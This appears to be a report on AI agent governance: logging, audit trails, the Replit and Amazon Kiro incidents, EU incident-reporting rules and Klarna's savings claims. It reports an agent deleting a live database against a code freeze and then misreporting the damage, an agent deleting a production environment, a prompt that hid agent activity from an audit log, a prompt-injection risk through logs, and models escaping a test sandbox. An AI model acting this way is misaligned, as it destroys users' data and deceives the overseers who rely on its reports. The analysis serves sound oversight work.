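Unlike the others, OpenTelemetry is a format rather than a theory of risk, and monitoring companies already support it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, names Datadog and Grafana among those building dashboards for it. The retailer could sensibly start with this format, add risk and control numbers from its own register, and try CASE's rule on a single agent.

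### Too much to store and read

Recording every step can produce a lot of data, though this is mostly a minor problem for the retailer. If each of its 40,000 refunds has 12 steps and the record of each step takes up 5 kilobytes, a year's log comes to 2.4 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

A log that includes full conversations grows quickly, because an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, and the log stores the early messages repeatedly. If each step adds one page, a 12-step run produces 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 pages instead of 12. The retailer can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and referring to it by number.

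Companies with millions of runs often keep logs of only a sample. They should sample whole runs, because sampling single steps at random would leave gaps in each trace. A 10% sample would contain about 40 of the retailer's 400 wrong refunds, enough to show that orders with several items are the problem. But if a fault occurred only five times a year, the sample would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing every case. It also wouldn't help most customers who disputed a refund, because their runs wouldn't be in it.

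The lamp payment ended without an error, so the common improvement of keeping every run that ends in an error might not have kept it. OpenTelemetry lists a few fields, such as the type of operation and the model, that software should fill in at the start of a step to help it decide what to keep, but the refund amount isn't one of them. The retailer should therefore keep a short record of every payment, and full records for a random sample and for every case that a reviewer or customer questions.

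### Private data about customers and staff

A refund conversation may include a customer's address, a photograph of their living room and their reasons for being upset. In OpenTelemetry, recording messages and the agent's instructions is optional. Leaving them out protects customers' privacy, but engineers may then lack the evidence they need to find out why an agent made a mistake.

The retailer can resolve much of this conflict by recording facts about each order instead of the customer's messages. The order number, number of items, amount paid and amount due would be enough to find the overpayments. The retailer could keep full conversations separately, let only a few people open them, and delete them after a short time unless there is a dispute. Groves points out that a company's existing rules for removing sensitive data also apply to agent traces that follow OpenTelemetry's format,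 but those rules may still miss an address that a customer types in the middle of a sentence.

Staff have a similar interest in privacy. A log that records how long each clerk spends reviewing a refund can reveal careless review, but a manager could also use it to push clerks to work faster, which would make the reviews worse. The retailer could show managers only team figures and let an auditor look up individuals when there is a specific reason.

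### Logs that an attacker changes or steals

A detailed log is valuable to a thief, especially if it contains passwords or payment credentials, so these should never be logged. Anyone who wants to hide something may also target the log. One of the 62 failures that Telukunta and colleagues collected involved a prompt that kept an agent's activity out of the audit log. The refund agent therefore shouldn't be the only system writing to its log, and the payment system should record each payment independently.

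CASE recommends signed records, and CAGE-1 calls for evidence that resists tampering. One common method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a record and that changes if the record does. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone later changes the lamp refund from $180 to $40, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and an auditor can find the mismatch.

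An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash. To detect this, the retailer could send the latest hash every day to an outside party, such as its audit firm, because a rewritten chain couldn't match the auditor's copy. This wouldn't help if the original entry was false or missing, so the retailer would still have to compare the log with the bank's statement.

Attackers can target monitoring software too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about MI9, which can take away an agent's tools, and call for testing it with deliberate attacks. The danger is greater when an AI model reads the log to make decisions, as in the email example. A customer could write a message that looks like an instruction to the model, which would then read it in the log.

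### What the agent did and why it did it

A log can show that the agent paid $180, but it is much weaker evidence of why. A log can also store the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but that reasoning may leave out what led to the decision. MI9's cognitive events have the same weakness, because they record the goals and plans that the agent's software reports.

The gap could widen if newer models write out less of their reasoning. A log of actions alone would be a poor substitute for that reasoning, because nothing in it reveals a problem with the lamp payment.

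Companies should therefore keep the reasoning text where they can get it and treat it as a lead rather than an explanation. If the refund agent writes that it paid $180 because "the whole order was damaged", an engineer knows where to look first, but not whether that was why the agent paid.

The retailer can test the cause. It could rerun the lamp case 20 times as an order for one item and 20 times as an order for three, using a test version of the payment tool and keeping everything else the same. If the agent overpaid in none of the single-item runs and in 14 of the three-item runs, the number of items would clearly matter, whatever reasons the agent had given. The retailer could then require approval for multi-item orders. But it can run this test only if the log holds the original inputs and versions, and if the vendor still offers the model that made the payment.

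## Agent failures at Replit and Amazon traced from action to loss

Outsiders investigating a real failure seldom have an agent log, and often have only a few public statements and screenshots. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after engineers reportedly let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to it. Replit's chief executive accepted that his product was at fault, whereas Amazon blamed how it had set up an engineer's access.

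### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. On 12 July 2025 he blogged about using Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). He was "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and leaving most of the programming to an AI. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he spent nine days working with the agent on an app for a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes, but the agent deleted the database.

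In a post on 18 July, Lemkin said the deletion had happened the day before. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes that post but dates the deletion to the 18th. A one-day discrepancy could decide whether a company met a legal deadline.

The agent's reports were unreliable. Lemkin said the agent had fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). In his screenshots, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", said it had "panicked" and admitted ignoring an instruction to show him all changes first. This confession, like the reasoning text in an agent log, may suggest the cause but does not establish it.

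The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to Dhaka Stream. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* confirms that Replit recovered the data. However, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose AI-generated summary refers to "permanent data loss".

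The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a way to roll an app back to an earlier state. According to that documentation, a rollback discards later database changes and the "AI conversation context", so a customer who restored the data this way might erase part of the record of what the agent had done. Copying the conversation first would be safer.

Masad wrote that the agent, working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from production, the live system. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit then separated the development and production databases and made rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe, which gives few details. The separation is the more important change, since it would protect the live data even if the agent ignored another freeze.

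### What happened at Amazon Web Services

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system customers use had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI agent, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Financial Times report relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon has never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

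In an online copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

Amazon replied publicly the day after the report. It said the interruption affected Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries, and was caused by "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

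The newspaper reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, but they leave it unclear what happened.

Amazon has an interest in clearing Kiro of blame because it sells the tool, and readers can't assess the newspaper's anonymous sources. The two accounts of the December interruption are still fairly compatible. Amazon acknowledges that AI tools were involved, and its explanation that access was too broad fits the employees' description of the permissions.

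### The two incidents across the six links

| Link | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Public: Masad answered for the product. Unknown: who was responsible for the agent from day to day | Unknown: Amazon has named nobody |
| Risk | Unknown: whether Replit or SaaStr had listed accidental deletion as a risk | Unknown: one source called the outages "entirely foreseeable", but no risk register is public |
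| Control | Public: the agent could change live data despite the freeze | Public: the engineer's access was too broad. Disputed: whether that was the whole cause |
| Human oversight | Public: the agent ignored an instruction to show changes first | Public: peer review is now mandatory. Known only from unnamed employees: there was no second approval |
| Agent log | Public: Lemkin's screenshots. Unknown: the full log | Unknown: neither the log nor the internal report is public |
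| Business impact | Public: the agent deleted about 2,400 records, which Replit recovered. Unknown: the cost in time and money | Public: one service failed in one region. Disputed: whether 13 hours was "brief". Unknown: the cost |

Neither case can be traced through to a dollar figure for the loss. Geeks Around Globe reports that Lemkin lost weeks of work, but he had used the agent for only nine days. It also reports that he spent more than $600 on Replit, but he paid that for the service, and it doesn't measure the loss from the deletion. To estimate its loss, SaaStr would need to know how long its staff spent checking the restored records and redoing work. Amazon would need to know how many hours its engineers spent on repairs and the value of any credits it gave to customers.

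### AI failure or access error

How a company labels an incident determines which department counts it. The security department normally handles an "access error" by tightening permissions, while the team that oversees AI might respond to an "AI failure" by retesting the agent or letting it do less on its own. An incident filed only as an access error might not count against the agent under the CASE framework's error allowance.

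Suppose a company has 40 incidents in a year. In 12 of them, an agent took a harmful action using access it should not have had. In another three, an agent did harm using access it was meant to have. The remaining 25 involved people who had too much access.

| Counting rule | AI failures | Access errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause each, access takes priority | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| One cause each, AI takes priority | 15 | 25 | 40 |
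| Every contributing cause | 15 | 37 | 52 |

A director who saw only the figure for AI failures would read 3 or 15, depending on a filing rule that the report might not mention. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports Amazon's statement that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If Amazon files incidents like this one only under access, its figures will tend to support that statement whether or not it is true.

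Amazon also called the involvement of AI "a coincidence", because the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. A person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but might have been much less likely to do so. Amazon could test this by giving 20 engineers and 20 runs of the agent the same task and permissions on a copy of the system. If the agent deleted the environment in six runs and no engineer did, Amazon would find it hard to call the agent's role a coincidence.

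### Recording several causes

The alternative is to record every cause that made a difference. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers a usable test, which treats an incident or malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it. If the newspaper's account is right, both sides' explanations pass this test, because Kiro's action and the excess permissions were each necessary for the environment to be deleted.

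| Contributing cause | Replit | Amazon | Who would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took a destructive action | Masad confirmed it | The newspaper's sources reported it | The team that builds the agent |
| The agent could reach a live system too freely | The later separation of databases suggests it | Amazon confirmed that access was too broad | Security |
| Nobody had to approve the action | Lemkin asked to see changes first, but the agent went ahead | Unnamed employees reported it, and Amazon later added peer review | The managers of the service |

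Replit and Amazon described their incidents in opposite ways, yet both responded by restricting access to live systems. Recording several causes for each incident would have shown this similarity and let a company with both incidents count them together.

The cause counts in the first example add up to 52, but there were only 40 incidents. If each incident cost $10,000, adding up the losses by cause would give a total of $520,000 instead of $400,000. The company should therefore give each incident a number and count its loss once in the total, even if several departments include it in their own reports.

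The list of causes could also become very long, because almost any missing control might have prevented the loss. A sensible limit is to list only controls that the company already required or decided to add afterwards. Peer review would qualify at Amazon because the company decided to add it afterwards, and it may also have been required already if engineers normally needed a second approval.

The Commission's test fails when two faults would each have caused the loss. If a faulty script had also been about to delete the same environment, removing only the script or only the agent would not have prevented the loss, so neither would count as a cause. A person needs to judge such cases. Departments also have a reason to blame one another, so the risk department should decide on the list, and internal audit should check a sample.

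Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that each incident has one simple cause. This is partly unfair, since the draft covers indirect causes and its test can identify several causes. The criticism is stronger for losses that build up as agents interact, where no single action does much harm.

If Amazon could record several causes, it wouldn't have to choose between two explanations that can both be right. Outsiders would still need the agent log to find out what the engineer had asked Kiro to do.

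### One incident and four deadlines

The same incident can start several legal deadlines, each with its own trigger. Suppose a New York-listed American bank has an Irish subsidiary that built its own agent to decide loan applications. At 9:00 one Monday in 2028, staff discover that a faulty update has made the agent reject everyone from certain neighbourhoods and overwrite their files. At noon the subsidiary classifies this as a major IT incident, and on Wednesday the parent bank decides that the damage is important to investors.

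The table uses the AI Act as amended in 2026. For the other three rules, it uses the deadlines in force in 2025, when the Replit and Amazon incidents happened. DORA requires European banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, and the GDPR is the EU's data protection law.

| Rule | What a company must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
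| DORA | A major IT incident at a financial firm | Classifying the incident as major | 4 hours for the first report, and no more than 24 hours after learning of the incident | Monday, 16:00 |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Learning of the breach | 72 hours | Thursday, 9:00 |
| US securities rules (Form 8-K) | A cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning important to investors | Deciding that the incident is material | Four business days | Tuesday of the second week |
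| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Learning of the incident | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | Tuesday of the third week |

The current *Article 73*, as published online by the European Commission, sets shorter limits of ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Within these limits, a provider (the company that develops the AI system or has it developed) must report as soon as it has established that the AI probably caused the harm. It may send an incomplete report first. Cloud companies and other essential services may face further deadlines under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours.

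Two of the reporting deadlines run from a decision by the company, so it may be tempted to delay that decision. DORA's 24-hour limit prevents most of this, and the American rules require companies to judge materiality without unreasonable delay. A shared record should store the time of each decision as well as the time of the incident. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), similarly has separate entries for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it was reportable.

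The bank may have to report only part of the incident under the AI Act. Where financial firms already have equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Rejecting applicants from certain neighbourhoods would probably qualify, because the Commission's draft gives a very similar example. The bank would probably report the overwritten files only to the authorities responsible for DORA and the GDPR. If it filed the whole event as an "IT incident", the people who handle AI Act reports might never hear about the rejected applicants.

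A provider that labels an incident "user error" could also conclude that it need not report it. The Commission's draft excludes incidents due to wrong, unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, but includes misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Not reporting would be hard to defend if the user had given an agent too much access, because providers can easily foresee this mistake.

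Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The draft gives changes to log files as an example. A rollback that discarded the agent's conversation could also affect that search.

### Which rules applied to Replit and Amazon

Article 73 applied to neither incident because it took effect on 2 August 2026 at the earliest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

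The regulation does not list Article 73 among the delayed provisions, so its reporting duty already formally exists. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission had also still not issued its final guidance in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

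Even in 2028, similar incidents would probably fall outside Article 73. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems also cover agents, but an ordinary coding assistant isn't automatically high-risk. It could be if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, though the amended law excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or automation from that category. The harm was also modest in both cases.

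A separate rule in the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, about two weeks after the Replit deletion. The Amazon interruption came later, but the failure of a tool for viewing costs is far from the kind of harm the law describes.

A much more serious case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, and argue that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first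 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. In November the Commission was questioning both companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The GDPR could have applied to the Replit incident. Executives' names and other details are personal data, and accidentally deleting them can be a breach even if no outsider sees them. But it isn't public whether SaaStr's database fell within the law's geographical scope. If it did, SaaStr would have had 72 hours to assess the breach, and Replit would have had to inform SaaStr without undue delay. With a working backup, SaaStr could probably have concluded that the people listed faced little risk and kept only an internal record. If it had believed the agent's claim that the data were gone, it might have reported a permanent loss to a regulator. A company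 should therefore check an agent's account of its own mistake before using it in a legal report.

There is no public sign that Amazon's interruption exposed or destroyed personal data, so the GDPR was probably irrelevant. DORA requires financial firms, rather than their suppliers, to report incidents. A European bank would have had to report only if losing Cost Explorer had caused a major incident at the bank, which is unlikely.

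The US rule applies to companies with publicly traded shares. Replit and SaaStr were private, and Amazon is so large that losing one cost tool in one region for 13 hours would almost certainly not have mattered to its investors. The public record therefore does not clearly show that any of the four rules required a report on either incident. A company that recorded only legally reportable incidents could have missed both, along with the warning that its agents had too much access.

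### How often agents fail

Neither incident is much help in estimating how often agents make such mistakes. The public heard about the first because Lemkin posted about it, and about the second because people talked to a newspaper. Journalists will rarely cover an agent that deletes a small company's test files, but an ordinary AWS outage becomes more newsworthy if an AI tool was involved. Databases built from news reports have the same selection bias and sometimes repeat factual errors, as the OECD's entry on Replit does.

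Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. If an agent made 10,000 changes and caused one outage, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about one in 395,000 to one in 1,800. Neither Replit nor Amazon has published how many changes its agents have made. To compare agents with people, Amazon would also need to match changes of similar difficulty made with similar permissions, since engineers may give agents the easier work.

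Both cases involved coding agents with access to live systems, so they are weak evidence about agents that answer customers or pay refunds. They show that an agent can delete live data against an explicit instruction, and that a user can't rely on the agent's account of the damage. A company can act on both points without knowing how often agents fail, but it needs its own records of successful and failed runs to decide how much further protection is worth paying for.

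## Klarna's customer service agent and the measurement of business impact

To decide how much protection an agent is worth, a company also has to know what the agent earns. Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, has used an AI assistant to answer customers' questions since early 2024. It has made unusually many public claims about how much work the assistant does and how much money it saves. But the public figures don't show what the assistant has earned after costs, or what its mistakes have cost customers.

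### Klarna's claims from 2024 to 2026

The assistant runs on OpenAI's technology. After one month, Klarna announced that it had held 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Customers were about as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries and settled their business in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement. These launch figures are now history. Klarna has since updated its claims about staff and savings:

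| Date | Equivalent in full-time agents | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (historical) | 700 | $40 million expected |
| March 2025 | 800 | More than $39 million in the past year |
| November 2025 | More than 853 | $60 million |
| August 2026 | 1,000 | No figure reported |

American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO* took the March 2025 figures from Klarna's IPO filing, and the trade publication CX Dive (2025) reported the November figures from a call with investors. The August 2026 figure is less certain because its source, Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* (2026), puts Klarna's active customers at 100 million, while Klarna reported 120 million.

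The claims are hard to reconcile. CX Dive reports 700 agents for the beginning of 2025, but Klarna was already claiming 800 in March. The period the $60 million covers is also unclear. If it is a yearly saving, savings had grown by about half. If it is the total since launch, only about $21 million was saved after the period covered by the March filing, and savings had probably slowed.

Klarna doesn't appear to have published how it measured any of this. Even the share of chats depends on whether Klarna credits the assistant with conversations it passes to a person. A customer who gives up after 90 seconds could shorten the average time, and one who phones instead of returning to the chat might not count as a repeat enquiry.

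### Why the work of 700 people is not money saved

A company can calculate a staff equivalent by estimating how many minutes an employee would have needed for each conversation, multiplying by the number of conversations, and dividing by the minutes an employee works. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 6.72 million minutes, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, the same conversations would have required more than 2,600 agents. The figure of 700 may well be reasonable, because the 11 minutes could include waiting and human agents often handle several chats at once. But the result depends heavily on the staff time assumed for each conversation, which readers can't check.

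The assistant saves Klarna money only if the company spends less as a result. If 50 clerks move from answering questions to other work, the payroll stays the same, although their new work may be worth something. Some of the conversations might also never have happened without the assistant, because customers who can get an answer in seconds at any hour will ask questions they would otherwise have looked up. Klarna would not have paid anyone to answer those questions.

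### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna's accounts include a line for customer service and operations costs, which covers more than the assistant's work but at least measures spending.

| Period | Cost | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $240 million | $287 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | $240 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $44 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million |

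*Klarna's AI Savings* (Wayt, 2024) treats the fall in this cost over the first nine months of 2024, while revenue grew 23%, as some evidence that AI was making a difference. The newsletter Fintech Takes, which gives the yearly figures, is more sceptical, with good reason. The cost fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant's launch, and by $37 million in 2024. If the assistant saved $39 million in 2024 and all of it appeared in this line, the cost would have risen by $2 million without it, despite the previous year's fall. That is possible if Klarna had run out of easy cuts, but the accounts can't confirm it.

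On the day it claimed the $60 million saving, Klarna (2025) also reported that the cost had since risen to $53 million. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports a cost of $112 million for the first half of the year, up from $102 million. These increases don't disprove the savings, because Klarna was growing and might have spent more without the assistant. In the second quarter, the cost rose by about 5% per active customer but fell by about 3% per dollar of purchases, so whether it grew faster than the business depends on how growth is measured. The release has no figures on the assistant's work, complaints or service quality.

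Klarna had 122 million active customers when it published its third-quarter results on 17 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced the "Klarna AI-assistant", a personal assistant that shops for customers. This product is separate from the customer service assistant, so future claims about "the AI assistant" will have to specify which one they cover.

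### The return to human agents

According to Female Invest, Klarna admitted in mid-2025 that its cost cutting had gone too far and led to "lower quality" service, and it began hiring people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI would handle the easy questions while people provided a VIP service (Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*). Klarna also tested a scheme in which some of its customers work as agents and log in on demand.

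Siemiatkowski's account is coherent, because an assistant can do the work of 853 people on easy questions while customers with hard questions get worse service. But dividing the work this way makes it misleading to compare the assistant with the staff. Suppose that 70 of every 100 questions are easy, and that staff satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones, which is 81% overall. The company then gives the easy questions to an assistant that satisfies 85% of the customers who ask them.

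| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (70) | People, 90% | Assistant, 85% |
| Hard questions (30) | People, 60% | People, 60% |
| All questions | 81% | 77.5% |

The assistant does worse than the staff did on the same questions, and overall satisfaction has fallen, but a report that compares the assistant's 85% with the staff's 60% would make the assistant look far better.

Klarna doesn't appear to have published savings, complaints and service quality for the same period and cases. The launch announcement came closest, but its quality figures covered a single month, its $40 million figure was a forecast, and it did not count complaints. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $60 million came from the service that Klarna had called lower quality a few months earlier.

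### Net business impact and harm to customers

A company that wants to know what an agent earns can start with this formula:

Net business impact = gross gain − running cost − human review − correction of errors − losses to the firm

The gross gain is the spending the agent avoids plus any extra profit it brings in. Running cost covers the model, the software and the engineers who maintain it. Human review is the time staff spend checking the agent's work, and correction is what they spend fixing mistakes. Losses are money the firm doesn't get back, such as excess payments, fines and the cost of incidents like those at Replit and Amazon. Each cost should appear only once, so compensation to a customer belongs under either correction or losses, but not both.

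Harm to customers needs its own line in the report because the firm may profit from it. Suppose a payments company's agent wrongly tells 2,000 customers that they owe a $15 late fee, and they all pay.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Gross gain (staff costs avoided) | $500,000 |
| Running cost | −$120,000 |
| Human review | −$90,000 |
| Correction of errors | −$40,000 |
| Losses to the firm | −$20,000 |
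| **Net business impact** | **$230,000** |
| Harm to customers, shown separately | 2,000 people overcharged by $30,000 in total |

If the company counted the fees as income, its net gain would be $260,000, and the agent would look better because of its mistake. The company should leave the fees out because money collected in error is not a gain. If it later repays the customers, the $30,000 is removed from the customers' line, but the staff time spent on repayments becomes a cost to the company.

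Some harm has no price, such as an evening lost trying to reach a human agent. For this harm, the separate line can give the number of people affected, as with privacy breaches. It would fit Klarna's existing category of "customer outcome risk", which the company's *Annual Report 2025* defines as actions or inactions by the company that lead to customer harm, including misleading communications.

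### What would have happened without the agent

The gross gain is the hardest term in the formula to estimate, because it depends on what the company would have spent without the agent. The previous year's spending is a poor guide to this, as Klarna's falling costs in 2023 show.

The most reliable way to measure an agent's business impact is to assign customers at random to the agent or to human staff. A company could send half to each, then compare costs, repeat contacts, complaints and losses for the two groups. It should count each customer in the group they started in, even if the agent later hands the case to a person. Otherwise, the hard cases that the agent hands over would count towards the staff's results, and the agent would look better than it is because only the easy cases would be left in its own.

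Random assignment can understate the agent's benefit in customer service when the two groups share the same staff. If the agent takes half of the questions, the queue for a person gets shorter, so service improves in the comparison group too. A staged rollout can avoid this by introducing the agent in one country or team at a time, in random order, and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. Klarna could have done this across the 23 markets where the assistant was available in its first month. With so few groups, though, a sales holiday in one large market could distort the result.

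### A randomised test at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba. The AI suggested a diagnosis and a solution to human agents, who could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the tool to 2,895 randomly chosen agents, while another 3,045 worked without it. All the agents in both groups had been in the job for less than a year.

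| Outcome | Effect of offering the tool | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.18 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 1.2 percentage points lower | 5.4 percentage points lower |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

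The first column of effects compares agents who had the tool, whether or not they used it, with agents who didn't have it. Agents used the tool in only about 29% of their chats on an average day, so the second column estimates the effect of using it in every chat, for agents who adopted it.

Customers were slightly happier, but they were as likely as before to return with the same problem, and they did so after 38% of chats. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a company is solving its customers' problems. The size of the saving also depends on the measure. The time to identify a problem fell by 7.9%, but whole chats became only about five seconds shorter. Agents handled between two and three chats at once on average, so shortening a chat by five seconds did not necessarily save five seconds of work.

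Agents who had previously received the highest ratings did worse with the tool, which the average does not show. Their ratings fell and more of their customers contacted support again. They also spent longer away from each chat, possibly because the suggestions disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Alibaba could have kept much of the benefit by giving the tool only to agents who needed it.

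Random assignment mattered because human agents with lower ratings tended to use the tool more. If the study had just compared users with non-users, some of those agents' weaknesses would have looked like effects of the tool. The study is still a limited guide to Klarna, because two of the six researchers work for Alibaba, AI models have improved greatly since early 2024, and helping a person to answer is different from answering alone. But a company could use the same design for an AI agent that works alone, and add its costs and customers' losses to the outcomes measured.

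### Value and risk on one page

There is a good case for showing directors these figures alongside the agent's risks. If the product team presents savings in March and the risk department presents incidents in May, nobody has to consider whether the savings came from skipping the reviews that would have prevented the incidents. A director who sees both together can ask how much it would cost to restore the reviews and whether the agent would still be worth having.

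A large gain may be used to excuse a serious risk. A saving of $60 million is precise, recurs every year and usually has an executive who takes credit for it, while "possible disclosure of customer data" is vague and may never happen. When a report shows the two together, readers will tend to give the saving more weight, even if the people a disclosure would harm get none of the money. Separate reports avoid this comparison, but people can still make it informally, with less information.

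A single page is therefore better, as long as it shows net business impact, harm to customers and the main risks separately, and puts the agent's compliance with fixed limits above all three.

### Limits that no gain may offset

A fixed limit is a condition that the agent must meet however profitable it is. By contrast, if the agent becomes more profitable, a board can reasonably raise its risk appetite, such as the $20,000 a quarter that the retailer's board might accept in overpayments. In an example from outside AI, Klarna's annual report describes a zero-tolerance approach to bribery, so the profit on a contract can't justify a bribe to win it. A board might similarly forbid a customer service agent from disclosing one customer's data to another, or from denying a refund that the law guarantees.

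Zero tolerance has to mean a fixed response to each serious failure, because no agent can avoid every failure in millions of conversations. For example, after any disclosure of another customer's data, the company could take away the agent's access to customer records until someone had found and fixed the cause, even if the lost savings were $100,000 a day. The company should set only a few such limits, because if it stopped its agent for every rude sentence, it would soon stop enforcing them. It should also apply them to its staff, because if people disclose data more often than the agent does, switching to people would leave customers worse off.

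A report of "no breaches" should also state how many conversations auditors checked. If they chose 1,000 at random and found no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In a month with 2.3 million conversations, a 0.3% rate would mean about 6,900 breaches.

The board should set the limits before it knows how much the agent will save, and managers whose bonuses depend on those savings shouldn't be able to waive them. The board may have good reasons to change a limit later, but the company should record who asked for the change, why, and how much the agent was saving at the time, so an auditor can check whether the board relaxes its limits when savings grow.

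## A shared record built and tested on one example

To put an agent's gains, losses and limits on one page, a company has to link data that several departments keep separately. The design below illustrates one way to do that and is not a published standard. The example retailer, its staff and its figures are fictional. It is British and much busier than the retailer that overpaid for the broken lamp. Its agent handles 40,000 refunds a month, paying those of up to £200 by itself and sending the 2,000 larger ones to a reviewer.

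### Eight tables and the identifiers that join them

The retailer keeps its record in eight tables. Some identifiers appear in more than one table, so software can match the rows. The European Union requires financial firms to use the same kind of structure for their registers of technology suppliers, with specific keys linking the standard templates.

| Table | One row for each | Key fields |
|---|---|---|
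| Agent version | Version of an agent | Agent number, version number, model, instructions, tools, returns policy in force, start and end times |
| Owner | Period in which one person answers for an agent | Agent number, name, job, start and end dates |
| Risk | Event that could cause harm | Risk number, agent number, description, number of the company-wide risk it belongs to |
| Control | Measure against a risk | Control number, risk number, what it does, whether software enforces it |
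| Logged action | Step that an agent takes | Action number, case number, agent and version numbers, control number, time, amount |
| Oversight decision | Check of an action by a person | Action number, reviewer's code, type of check (review or audit), selection method, decision, reason, seconds taken |
| Outcome | Payment and its consequences | Action number, payment number, amount paid, amount due, later costs, incident number |
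| Incident | Event that needs investigation | Incident number, risk number, causes, time of detection and of each later decision |

The next table shows which identifier joins each pair, with the values for one refund from March.

| Pair | Identifier in both tables | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and agent version | Agent number | A-02 |
| Agent version and risk | Agent number | A-02 |
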